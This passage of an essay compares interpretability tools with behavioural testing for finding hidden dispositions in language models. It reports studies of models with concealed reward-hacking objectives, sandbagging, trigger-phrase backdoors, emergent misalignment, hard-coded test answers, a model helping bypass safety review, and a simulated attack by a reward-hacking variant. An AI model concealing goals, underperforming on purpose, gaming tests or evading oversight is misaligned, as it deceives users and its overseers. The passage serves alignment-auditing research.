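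A related view, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call interpretationism, holds that a system has beliefs and desires if its behaviour makes sense as that of a rational agent who has them. They apply both views to agents in a simulated town called Smallville. One agent's written description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and the agent invited every resident and asked what activities they would like. Little besides the goal connects those conversations. The programmers had written this goal in a file, but a latent goal is not written down, so an investigator has to infer it from the conversations.

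Other views of belief require more than behavioural dispositions. Representationalists require internal states that stand for what the system believes. Eric Schwitzgebel counts dispositions to have conscious experiences as part of belief, so a system with only the behavioural dispositions would be a borderline believer. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examine both internal representations and dispositions to act. The lender's borrowers lose money whichever of these views is correct. But if a goal is represented internally, researchers might find the representation before the model acts on it.

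### Tools for reading and changing internal activity

Researchers study a model's dispositions and goals with four main white-box tools, which read or change its internal activity. All four give post-hoc explanations, so Rudin's warning that an explanation may misdescribe the model applies to them. They have an advantage over a simplified copy of the model because researchers can often change the internal state an explanation describes and see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

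**Sparse autoencoders** break an activation, the list of numbers inside a model at one point in its computation, into parts that people may recognise. A small network learns to copy activations through a very wide middle layer. In the simplest version, training minimises

(squared error of the copy) + λ × (total activity in the middle layer),

where λ is a price on activity, much as CORELS puts a price on rules. Because activity is costly, only a few units respond to any one activation. Chalmers describes an autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet with 34 million units, of which about 100 were active at a time. Just under half seemed interpretable, though Claude itself did the interpreting. One responded to text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, the model talked about the bridge obsessively. This is evidence from both information and use.

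Training rewards only accurate copying, so someone has to name the units afterwards. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a name can predict when a unit is active even if it describes only something that accompanies what the unit does. The number of units also affects how finely the autoencoder divides concepts. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one correct division, and suggest choosing whichever best serves the purpose, such as predicting or controlling behaviour.

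The main difficulty in looking for dispositions is that most units correspond to concepts. One unit in Claude 3 Sonnet was active when the model was being sycophantic (flattering the user or agreeing too readily). Chalmers observes that a model can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy. The unit could still help detect sycophancy, but its activity does not establish that the model aims to flatter.

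**Persona vectors** start with a named trait. The method has four steps:

1. Researchers write pairs of instructions, one that brings out the trait and one that suppresses it. According to *Steering at the Source* (2026), the original version used five pairs and 20 questions, which gives 200 responses.
2. In the version that Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) use in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, another model then scores each response, and the researchers discard any that are incoherent or fail to follow the instruction.
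3. They average the activations in each group and subtract one average from the other. The difference is the persona vector, *v*.
4. To test it, they add *v* to the model's activations while it answers neutral questions, and check whether the trait appears.

In the fourth step, Moskvoretskii and colleagues replace each activation *h* with

*h* + *c* × μ × *v*/‖*v*‖,

where μ is the typical length of an activation at that layer and ‖*v*‖ is the length of *v*. With *c* at 0.1, the push is a tenth as long as a typical activation.

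One study treated a persona as a "behavioral disposition" and traced four of them (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) through the training of OLMo-3, an open model with seven billion parameters. Usable vectors for these personas appeared after 0.22% of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and vectors from early checkpoints still steered the finished assistant. This is good evidence that a model can carry the basis of a disposition through all its later training, but it is not evidence that the finished assistant is disposed to be evil when nobody adds the vector.

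The method also requires someone to suspect the trait first. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) deals with this partly by covering many traits, with vectors for 53 of them that it adds at increasing strengths. Any such list is unlikely to include "favours lenders when the borrower has no list of fees".

**Activation oracles** let a researcher ask open questions about a model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) train a copy of a model to accept another model's activations as part of its prompt. The researcher runs the model under study on some text and adds its activations to the oracle's own at placeholder positions in the prompt. The prompt also contains an ordinary question, such as what the model's goal is, and the oracle writes an answer.

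The oracle learns from about a million examples of three kinds: questions about instructions given to a model, yes-or-no questions about a text, and exercises in predicting the words before or after the activations. Karvonen and colleagues then use it on models with secrets. In their illustration, a model has learned to give hints about the word "tree" without saying it, and the oracle's answers identify both the game and the word. The word's absence from the text the model was reading matters because an oracle may reconstruct that text from the activations and answer from it, as *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes. Such an answer would give the researcher no more information than a careful reading of the transcript.

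**Natural-language autoencoders** need no question at all. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two models at Anthropic. One, the verbalizer, turns an activation *h* into a short English text. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to recover *h*. Training reduces the squared distance between *h* and the reconstruction ĥ. The researchers report the result as

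1 − (average squared distance from *h* to ĥ) / (average squared distance from *h* to the mean activation),

which is 0 for a reconstructor that always guesses the mean and 1 for a perfect one. Practice on summaries of the preceding text brought the figure to 0.3–0.4, and full training raised it to 0.6–0.8.

In one demonstration, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model wrote the second line, the verbalizer's text already referred to a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in that text, along with related words, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. The new rhyme then appeared about half the time. The verbalizer's texts can contain false details, such as a king who is never mentioned in the passage about a dynasty that the model was given, so the researchers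 look for themes that recur across neighbouring words.

Šekrst and Geld object that the training checks only whether a text identifies an activation. The text could let the reconstructor find *h* while misdescribing what *h* does, just as a shelf number lets a librarian find a book without describing its contents. Their best example is an experiment in which the researchers changed "even numbers are rewarded" to "penalized" and the model's choices changed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the text as revealing the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that a representation of the instructions, or a simple tendency towards certain answers, would have responded in the same way. The experiment shows that the state affects the choice, but not which of Chalmers's attitudes, if any, the state is.

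Newer work gives the objection some support. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the number of false claims and drew on several layers at once. They also found that long training can make the texts worse for some auditing tasks, as one would expect if a text can allow good reconstruction without being a good explanation.

### Whether there are goals to find

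These tools could be excellent and still find no goals, because there may be none. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, make the best case for doubting that failures come from stable goals. They divide a model's error into bias, a consistent pull towards the wrong result, and variance, which is scatter between attempts at the same task:

error = bias² + variance.

Incoherence here means the share of a model's error that comes from variance. Suppose a program scores 1 if it passes a test and 0 if it fails. If a model's programs fail in 30% of attempts, the average score is 0.7, so bias² is 0.3² = 0.09, variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and incoherence is 70%. If they fail in 90% of attempts, bias² is 0.81, variance is 0.09, and incoherence is 10%. A model that consistently pursued a wrong goal should look more like the second case.

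Hägele and colleagues sampled at least 30 model answers to most of their questions, which covered science, general knowledge, programming and AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. Even on the same question, longer attempts were about as accurate as shorter ones but varied more. Larger models were more coherent on easy questions and tended to be less coherent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably resemble industrial accidents more than the pursuit of a stable aim.

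Defenders of latent goals can answer that scattered errors on a hard problem may reflect limited skill. A chess player who badly wants to win still blunders unpredictably in difficult positions. The tasks also had clear right answers, and the researchers believe the models' training had rewarded roughly the right thing. They warn that bias could dominate where training rewards the wrong thing. Model Q would get every question about fees right as long as the borrower had the list, so a study of this kind would find no error to divide into bias and scatter. The models tested, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, are also well behind those of late 2026.

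*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) instead assigns a model a goal and measures how fully the model uses its abilities to pursue it. For example, an agent that can read any loan offer correctly, but reads only four out of ten when told to find the cheapest, is not fully using its ability. This is a useful measure of effort, but a model could score perfectly and still have no aim beyond the latest instruction.

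The best argument that explanation has a stable target comes from Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Goals and preferences belong to that character rather than to the model, just as the goals in a novel belong to its characters rather than to the printed book. On this view, one can predict the effect of training a model to give a certain response to a prompt by asking what sort of character would respond that way.

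This view explains why a model trained to write insecure code in answer to ordinary requests may also start to express a wish to harm people. Someone who secretly sabotages code is more likely to be malicious in general, so the training makes a malicious character more probable. The wider change does not occur if the training prompts openly ask for insecure code. The code is essentially the same in both cases, so no one could predict the difference from the code alone.

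Marks and colleagues also discuss evidence suggesting that the character depends heavily on context. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing a secret goal, the model continued with a plan to make paperclips. Marks and colleagues think it very implausible that training gave Claude this goal, and suspect that the model borrowed it from stories about dangerous AI. Emotional conversations can also move a model's activations away from the region associated with the Assistant. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that the equation was correct, answered "No", and then corrected itself.

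Marks and colleagues suggest that in cases like the last one the model is trying to portray a coherent character and failing. That may be right, but if any out-of-character behaviour can count as a poor portrayal, it is hard to say what would refute the theory. They are also unsure whether the Assistant is the only source of goals. The network may be like a simulation engine with no goals of its own, or it may have its own goals and play the Assistant to serve them. In the second case, even a full understanding of the character would miss the most important goals.

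In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, a later seminar abstract, Chalmers argues that people talk to "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, and that each is tied to the memory of a conversation rather than being the abstract model. The lender's assistant and the charity's would then be different agents, and a goal found in one might be absent from the other, even though both run on the same weights.

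That would weaken the case for looking for goals more than the case for looking for dispositions. With its weights and settings fixed, a model has some probability of leaving out the fee in each context, whatever one takes the agent to be. A disposition can also depend on context and still be stable, as when someone is reliably patient with customers and short with colleagues. The two sides disagree about whether a few goals can summarise the table of contexts and probabilities. "Favours the lender when the borrower can't check" is worth treating as a goal if it correctly predicts cases beyond those used to infer it, including cases where serving the lender requires a different action. If every new context needs its own entry in the table, there is no goal to find. So far, the evidence is better for broad traits, such as malice spreading from code to conversation, than for any particular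 aim that a model keeps across conversations and adapts its actions to serve.

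## The view that behavioural tests are enough, and how they compare with looking inside

Whether a model has goals matters less to someone who only wants to know what it will do. If the lender's assistant leaves out the fee for two in five of the borrowers who have no list, those borrowers lose the same amount of money whether the cause is an aim, a habit of style or something that has no name yet. On this view, developers and deployers should judge a general-purpose model by testing it widely and recording its mistakes, which they can do without knowing how it works inside.

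### Trusting a record without a mechanism

Medicine offers strong precedents for relying on test results without understanding the mechanism. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they have long used lithium to stabilise mood while its mechanism remained uncertain. Plausible mechanisms have also sometimes misled them badly. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing more tissue would make cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to protect them, but stopped early because more people got cancer in that group than in the comparison group.

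Employers also judge people by how they perform. A hospital can't examine a new radiologist's neurons, and she may have thought of her reasons for a diagnosis after making it, so the hospital looks at how often she has been right.

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan argues more generally that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination, and can often achieve that goal directly. For instance, a lender worried about discrimination can compare the model's scores for applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. Krishnan also argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can tell whether a particular technical property provides it. Guide Labs tries to supply a precise meaning with its five conditions, but a developer that met all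 five would still have to say what the explanation was for.

*Beyond transparency* (2025) proposes computational reliabilism, a theory of when trust in an algorithm is justified. Under this theory, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. The evidence of reliability comes from outside the algorithm, and includes formal methods, performance measures, the expertise of the people who built it and their research culture. This is a broader standard than a good test score, but it leaves open what the algorithm has to be reliable at. COMPAS can be assessed on how reliably it predicts rearrest. A general-purpose model might translate well and judge loans badly, so it can't be called reliable or unreliable until someone specifies the task.

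The comparison with drugs is limited in the same way, because regulators approve a drug for a named condition after trials on patients who have it. Aspirin's success with headaches was not evidence that it would cure malaria. The precedent therefore supports testing a language model for a fixed decision such as credit scoring, but it gives much less support to a verdict on the model as a whole.

Unlike most tests of models, a trial also measures what happens to patients. In a well-known case of decision dependency, a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia ranked patients with asthma as safer than average because hospitals had usually sent them straight to intensive care. A test on further records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the network's accuracy, but a hospital that used it to choose who needed intensive care would have denied that care to patients with asthma.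 Defenders of testing can fairly reply that such a hospital would have tested the wrong thing, but somebody has to notice the mistake, and a readable model makes that much easier in this case.

Approving a general-purpose model is more like licensing a doctor than approving a drug, because a doctor's licence covers patients whom no examiner foresaw. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) asks whether regulators should license clinical AI in a similar way. The US Food and Drug Administration has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, mostly for narrow, well-defined tasks, but language models don't fit that framework well. Under the proposal, as Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* describes it, a regulator could suspend or revoke a model's licence and would keep a public database of disciplined models. The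 supervising clinician and the institution would be liable for harm under a restricted licence, and liability would move to the developer as the model gained autonomy.

Licensing works for doctors partly because examiners already know a lot about people. Someone who can diagnose a rare disease can almost certainly count tablets. Language models have a less familiar pattern of strengths, so success on one task is weaker evidence about another. The same failure rate also does more harm at a larger scale. If 0.3% of cases involve a serious mistake, a doctor who sees 2,000 patients a year makes six, while a model used ten million times makes 30,000. On the other hand, testers can put a model through more cases in a day than a doctor sees in a year, and a correction can reach every copy.

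### Testing as the near-term choice for language models

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) says that if his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risk, he would pay for a massive amount of adversarial testing, in which large and varied teams of people and AI systems try to expose weaknesses. He would rely on those teams for his main assessments in the near term. Potts works on interpretability and calls it one of his favourite research areas, so he has no motive to understate its value.

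His example is GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that became extremely sycophantic. The problem showed up in the model's behaviour, informal analysis found the causes, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later training and the system prompt. As far as is publicly known, nobody needed to find circuits or read activations.

Potts supports the behavioural view only up to a point. He would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because he thinks behavioural tests will inevitably start to fail as the stakes rise and situations become more adversarial. The tests he imagines would assess a given model "in a given deployment scenario", so the testers would know what the model is for.

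AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues against looking inside models, using an argument close to Rudin's about simplified copies. A paragraph that explains terabytes of weights has to leave out the unusual cases, where the risks often are. The commentary also cites disappointing results. Google DeepMind's researchers found that sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages, and the company made that line of work a lower priority.

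However, the commentary doesn't recommend relying on tests alone. It favours reading and adjusting patterns of activity across many neurons, which is how persona vectors work. Its argument about unusual cases applies equally to behavioural tests, because any list of tests leaves out most such cases.

### What a thousand clean tests establish

Suppose a developer tests a model 1,000 times and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% and solving gives

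*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003.

A model that failed more than 0.3% of the time would have less than a 5% chance of passing 1,000 tests in a row. If a model passes all 1,000, the developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is no higher than 0.3%. For *n* tests with no failures, this upper limit is approximately 3/*n*.

| Clean tests | Highest failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures this allows in 10 million uses |
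|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

The true failure rate may be far below the limit, or zero. For drafting emails, 30,000 awkward sentences in ten million would be an excellent record. But if a failure means telling someone with chest pain to go back to bed, the developer needs a much lower limit and proportionally more tests to establish it.

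The tests also have to be independent. If the developer wrote 20 scenarios and had software produce 50 variants of each, the model might respond the same way to every variant of a scenario. In the worst case, the developer effectively has 20 tests instead of 1,000, and the limit rises from 0.3% to 14%.

The most demanding assumption is that the tests are a random sample of the uses. Suppose they represent nine-tenths of real conversations and nobody tested the remaining tenth. The failure rate in that tenth could be as high as 100%, so the upper limit on the failure rate for all conversations is 0.9 × 0.3% + 10%, or a little over 10%. More tests of the same kind would hardly lower it. Model Q, which hides the fee only from a lender's borrowers who have no list, could pass a million tests in which the borrower has a list.

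Random sampling would solve that problem, but the developer can't sample from uses that don't exist yet. Even where a deployer can sample at random, it can miss rare failures. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is with a borrower who has no list, and the model omits the fee in 40% of those. The overall failure rate is 0.004%, so 1,000 random tests have a 96% chance of finding no failures. Over ten million conversations, about 400 borrowers would still not be told about a £200 fee.

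Duede (2022) argues that past reliability alone cannot justify scientists in relying on a deep learning model, whether the evidence comes from deep learning in general or from that model's performance on data it was not trained on. This seems too strict for uses like those tested, because the calculation above gives a guarantee for them. But the objection is right for unforeseen uses, which distinguish a general-purpose model from COMPAS.

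Adversarial testers look for the worst cases instead of sampling at random, so they find failures much faster, but their results don't give a failure rate. If a skilled team searches for a month and finds nothing, the developer has some evidence that failures are hard to find, but can't apply the 3/*n* formula. The most practical argument for white-box tools is that they might give such a team a hint about where to search.

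### Searching for a hidden objective

Researchers can test whether the tools help by hiding something in a model and asking others to find it. This is a practice *alignment audit*, an investigation of a model for unintended or hidden dispositions and goals. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues published the best-known example in March 2025. They gave a model a reward-hacking objective, meaning an aim of scoring well on the measure used in training whether or not that serves the user, and the model concealed this aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams then investigated the model without knowing what they were looking for, and three of them found the objective.

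The game showed that people can uncover a concealed aim, but not how often they would. Three of the four teams succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The game also tested only one model with one objective. Researchers cannot simply repeat it, because people who know the answer cannot play again.

Sheshadri and colleagues also mention a game about sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on tests. In that game, access to only inputs and outputs (black-box access) was not enough to identify the sandbagging models. This result is a serious problem for anyone who would rely on behaviour alone. A model that gives a wrong answer on purpose can produce the same text as one that can't answer correctly, so a tester who sees only the answers may be unable to tell them apart.

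### AuditBench and its 56 models

Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent to investigate many models because human auditors are scarce. They implanted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others depend on the context. One model favours Russia's geopolitical interests when discussing policy, and another gives Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally.

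The researchers implanted each of the 14 behaviours in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents that describe the behaviour. They made two versions of each model, one more secretive than the other, for a total of 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. All of them display their behaviour more than the original Llama does, but their responses rarely acknowledge it.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model being tested and write that model's instructions, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to name ten suspicions, and it succeeded if another model judged that any of them matched the implanted behaviour. In each set-up, it made 16 attempts at each of the 56 models.

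The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with chat alone. The best tools were black-box ones, which elicit unusual kinds of output, such as a continuation of plain text with no chat format, the *user's* next message, or the rest of an answer the investigator has started. The agent did no better when given these options directly. Its success rate rose only when a second model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time, ran them all and returned the results.

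| Extra tool | Kind | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None (chat only) | black-box | 35.5% |
| Plain-text continuation, automated | black-box | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, automated | black-box | 53.2% |
| Supplying the opening words, automated | black-box | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | white-box | 22.3% |

The researchers tried five white-box tools, including sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, which helped on some models and hurt on others. On the less secretive models trained on documents, the agent's average success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% with a white-box tool. On the less secretive models trained on conversations, it stayed at about 34%. On the more secretive models of both kinds, it fell by between three and four percentage points.

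The averages hide differences between models. One model expresses scepticism about AI regulation, but only when it discusses specific legislation. In the less secretive, document-trained version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 attempts by chatting. It succeeded in eight with a sparse autoencoder, because units related to AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. It succeeded in 14 with an activation oracle and in 15 with two of the automated black-box tools. For the model that favours Anthropic's researchers, no white-box tool helped. When the agent had that model write users' messages, the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent then found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts.

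The overall gap between 58.0% and 35.5% makes the black-box tools look somewhat better than they are. Most of the gain came from models trained on documents, where plain-text continuation succeeded more than 80% of the time. Asking such a model to continue a document is close to asking it for its training data. On the hardest group, the more secretive models trained on conversations, no tool of either kind raised success by more than 2.1 points, and the average success rate across tools was 22.2%. If a real model were as hard to audit as these, the agent would usually miss the problem with any of the tools.

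The comparison was also uneven, which may have hurt the white-box tools. Three of the five reported on the model's activity during 50 fixed, generic prompts, whereas the automated black-box tools could create new situations in response to a hint from the agent. A behaviour that depends on the user's employer may leave no trace in activity recorded during prompts that don't mention an employer.

The investigator agent caused some of the failures. One model cheats on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. The autoencoder identified units related to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Honesty steering also led some models to admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that stronger agents may need less help using such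 tools, and Claude Haiku 4.5 is far from the strongest model of late 2026.

The scoring does not penalise the agent for nine wrong suspicions, and every model tested had a hidden behaviour to find. In practice, a developer who receives ten suspicions about a model has to investigate all ten, and the model may have no hidden behaviour at all.

### CHIVE and behaviours nobody implanted

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied odd behaviours that nobody had deliberately put into the model. Their system, CHIVE, runs a model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations, and samples 30 responses to each. An AI investigator picks out unexpected behaviours and runs counterfactual experiments on them.

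In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain a program containing a function `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random fraction by its first input, rounds down and adds the second, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, typically giving it as 2 to 9. When the investigator renamed the inputs *a* and *b*, the mistake appeared in only one of 30 responses, so the original names had apparently caused most of the errors. Another investigation found that a model had helped an employee covertly bypass safety review and legal oversight because of a line in its instructions to be "direct, honest, and bold".

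The researchers turned these experiments into claims of the form "this edit will change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points". They labelled a claim true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points and false if it had changed the rate by at most 15, and they discarded the claims in between. The labels therefore come from measured behaviour rather than anyone's opinion of the cause. The false claims were still plausible, because the investigator had thought those edits worth trying.

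A second AI agent, the predictor, then read a conversation and a claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs, it could also use one of three activation-reading tools up to five times per claim. The table gives the AUC for the 1,294 claims about Gemma (guessing scores 50%).

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
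|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.4% | 81.0% | 80.8% | 81.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.9% | 81.0% | 81.2% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.3% | 78.4% | 65.4% | 74.6% |

No tool improved any predictor, and two of them made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. Changing the number of consultations made no difference, and the tools also didn't help with a second target model, Qwen3-8B. The researchers had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to get better results from each tool, without success. Karvonen also led the work that introduced activation oracles, so this result hardly comes from a hostile critic.

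The tools did affect the answers. In one case, Gemma was asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch and looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. The name appeared once in the prompt, as the default setting of an unrelated tool. From the conversation alone, Opus leaned towards the right answer, that changing the default would stop the behaviour. It switched to a wrong answer after seeing the autoencoder's texts, which were about famous streamers, because xqc is one. In another case, a tool correctly showed that Gemma was repeating a memorised association unrelated to the surrounding text.

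Helpful and harmful changes of this kind roughly cancelled out. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus was more likely to say that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. The tool's texts usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only three of the 479 true claims.

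Karvonen and colleagues also tested a common defence of these tools, that they suggest explanations for people to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had presented four cases in which a natural-language autoencoder revealed why a model behaved oddly. In one, the model ignored a calculator's wrong result because it had already worked out the sum. Two Claude models that predate that work read a plain description of each behaviour and guessed its cause. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. So once somebody has noticed a behaviour, good guesses about its cause are easy to produce, and the hard part is telling which guess is right.

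Asking the model about itself had no special advantage either. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to predict how edits would change its own behaviour, and it became nearly as good at this as Opus. But a different model trained on the same data about Qwen3-8B did just as well. The researchers found no sign that a model has private knowledge of what causes its behaviour.

These results support the behavioural view up to a point. A complete CHIVE investigation costs about $2 and gives an answer that none of the three tools could match. But that answer came from experiments, and the results count against judging a model only by reading the transcripts. A strong model that did this got about a quarter of the claims wrong.

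### Why implanted and natural behaviours give different results

Activation-reading tools helped in some audits of models with implanted behaviours, but not in audits of natural ones. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this is because narrow training leaves something out of place. In the model that hints at the word "tree", for example, "tree" is active even when the conversation has nothing to do with trees, so an auditor can list the active concepts, cross off those expected from the text and look at the remainder. With `randomNum`, nothing remains, because the names "max" and "min" are in the prompt and the wrong range is in the answer. A tool that reports both gives the auditor no new information, since she needs to know how they are connected.

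The activations may contain that connection in a form that current tools miss, or finding it may require tracing the model's weights and circuits. The experiment can't show which, because all three tools read only activations.

Sheshadri and colleagues give a similar warning about their own models. Narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model's internal activity, so their models may be easier to audit than a model whose bad behaviour emerged diffusely. They also left Llama's existing quirks in place, so an agent could find a real problem and get no credit for it. Their main results come from a single base model.

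CHIVE has the opposite bias because it settles every question by running an experiment on the prompt, so a tool that reads the model's internals can at best predict the experiment's result. The researchers acknowledge this, and value CHIVE as a stand-in for questions that no edit to the prompt can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. They also barred tools that change a model's activity, since using these is too close to running the experiment. Nobody knows how high a perfect predictor could score.

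CHIVE also keeps only behaviours that occur in at least 30% of responses to a prompt, because rarer ones are hard to measure with 30 samples. The comparison therefore excludes rare failures, which may not appear in a thousand tests.

Neither experiment covers a case like Model Q's. Researchers deliberately implanted AuditBench's dispositions, which extend across many contexts. The behaviours in CHIVE arose naturally, but each is a reaction to one prompt. A bias towards whoever deploys the model might arise by accident in training, appear in one conversation in 10,000 and affect a whole class of borrowers. No result so far shows whether white-box tools would help to find such a bias.

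### What result would favour each side

Accurate forecasts based on behavioural tests would be the strongest evidence that such tests are enough. A developer could publish a predicted failure rate for a use that the test writers had not considered, and a deployer could then measure the actual rate. If such forecasts proved accurate across many unrelated uses, and evidence from inside the model did not improve them, there would be little reason to look inside.

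The case for white-box tools would be strengthened most if they found a problem before any test did. If one conversation in 10,000 involves a borrower without a list, and the model omits the fee in 40% of those conversations, a tester who samples at random needs about 75,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing an omission. An auditor who suspects that the list matters needs only six conversations with borrowers who don't have one for the same chance. A tool that reliably led auditors to such suspicions about natural behaviours, which ordinary tests then confirmed, would be very useful even if it explained nothing by itself.

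A fair contest would give both sides equal budgets, since automated testing is cheap and a skilled team could also think of borrowers without a list. Some of the models should have no faults. Otherwise, a tool that raises ten alarms about every model would look better than it is.

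## Whether a known disposition predicts conduct in an unforeseen use

Knowing that a model favours lenders helps the debt charity only if it helps predict how the model will treat the charity's callers. On the dispositional view, a fault found in one use should predict conduct in another. AuditBench and similar contests measured whether investigators could find a fault, not whether this prediction holds. The evidence on that comes from training experiments, from small models with a deliberate ambiguity, and from incidents in 2026 in which models attacked real computer systems during tests.

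### Narrow training and broad changes in conduct

Training a model on one narrow task can change its behaviour in unrelated uses, which suggests that its conduct in different uses has shared causes. In 2025 experiments, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a coding request with code that has an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight such questions, the trained model gave harmful or malicious answers about 20% of the time, and the original GPT-4o never did. This effect became known as emergent misalignment.

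Betley's group also trained a version in which the code was flawed only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. That model gave harmful answers on many subjects when the phrase was present and hardly any when it was absent, so a tester who did not know the phrase would have found little wrong. Researchers at OpenAI later used a sparse autoencoder to look for a shared cause. They found a unit associated with morally dubious characters, and changing its activity made the harmful answers more or less frequent. This is good evidence that one internal state can affect a model's behavior in many uses. But it gives a deployer little help in predicting behavior in any particular use, since even the affected model answered most questions acceptably.

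Anthropic reported a similar spread in September 2026. It trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that encouraged reward hacking, then placed it in a simplified simulation of the hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. The variant carried out the attack in 38% of runs (error range roughly 26% to 52%), while none of the eight ordinary Claude models did. This is a smaller generalization than the one from insecure code to ruling the world, because cheating on a training task is fairly similar to attacking a company to obtain a hidden answer.

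### Predicting an untested rule from inside a model

Model P and Model Q, the two invented loan assistants, agreed on every test and differed only in a mechanism that no test activated. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) deliberately created a comparable situation by training 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. In the training data, every acceptable string had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and nested them properly, as in (()), while every unacceptable string did neither. A model could therefore classify every training string correctly either by counting the brackets or by checking how they were nested. A model that counted would accept the string ))((, while one that checked nesting would reject it.

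All 270 models were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings, but their answers differed on strings like ))((. Of the models, 66 accepted every such string and 28 rejected at least 90% of them. Another 18 classified them by the first bracket alone, which they did not do with familiar strings.

Li and colleagues tried to predict which rule a model would apply to new strings, using only its activity on familiar ones. They looked for attention heads (components that select which symbols to draw on) that picked out the places where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the new strings. Such heads were present in 68% of the models that did so.

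The dispositional view needs forecasts like this one, which could not have been made from behaviour on the familiar strings. The forecast was less reliable for models trained with unfamiliar settings, with its AUC falling from 85% to 73%. Some of the heads also worked against the rule they predicted. When the researchers flattened the attention patterns in models with one common type of head, those models followed the nesting rule more closely. A sign can thus predict behaviour without causing it, as a fever can indicate an infection that it is helping the body to fight.

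Li and colleagues knew both candidate rules and could check their forecasts on hundreds of models, but the developer of a general-purpose model usually has one model to examine and no list of the rules it might have learned.

### From a single action to two dispositions

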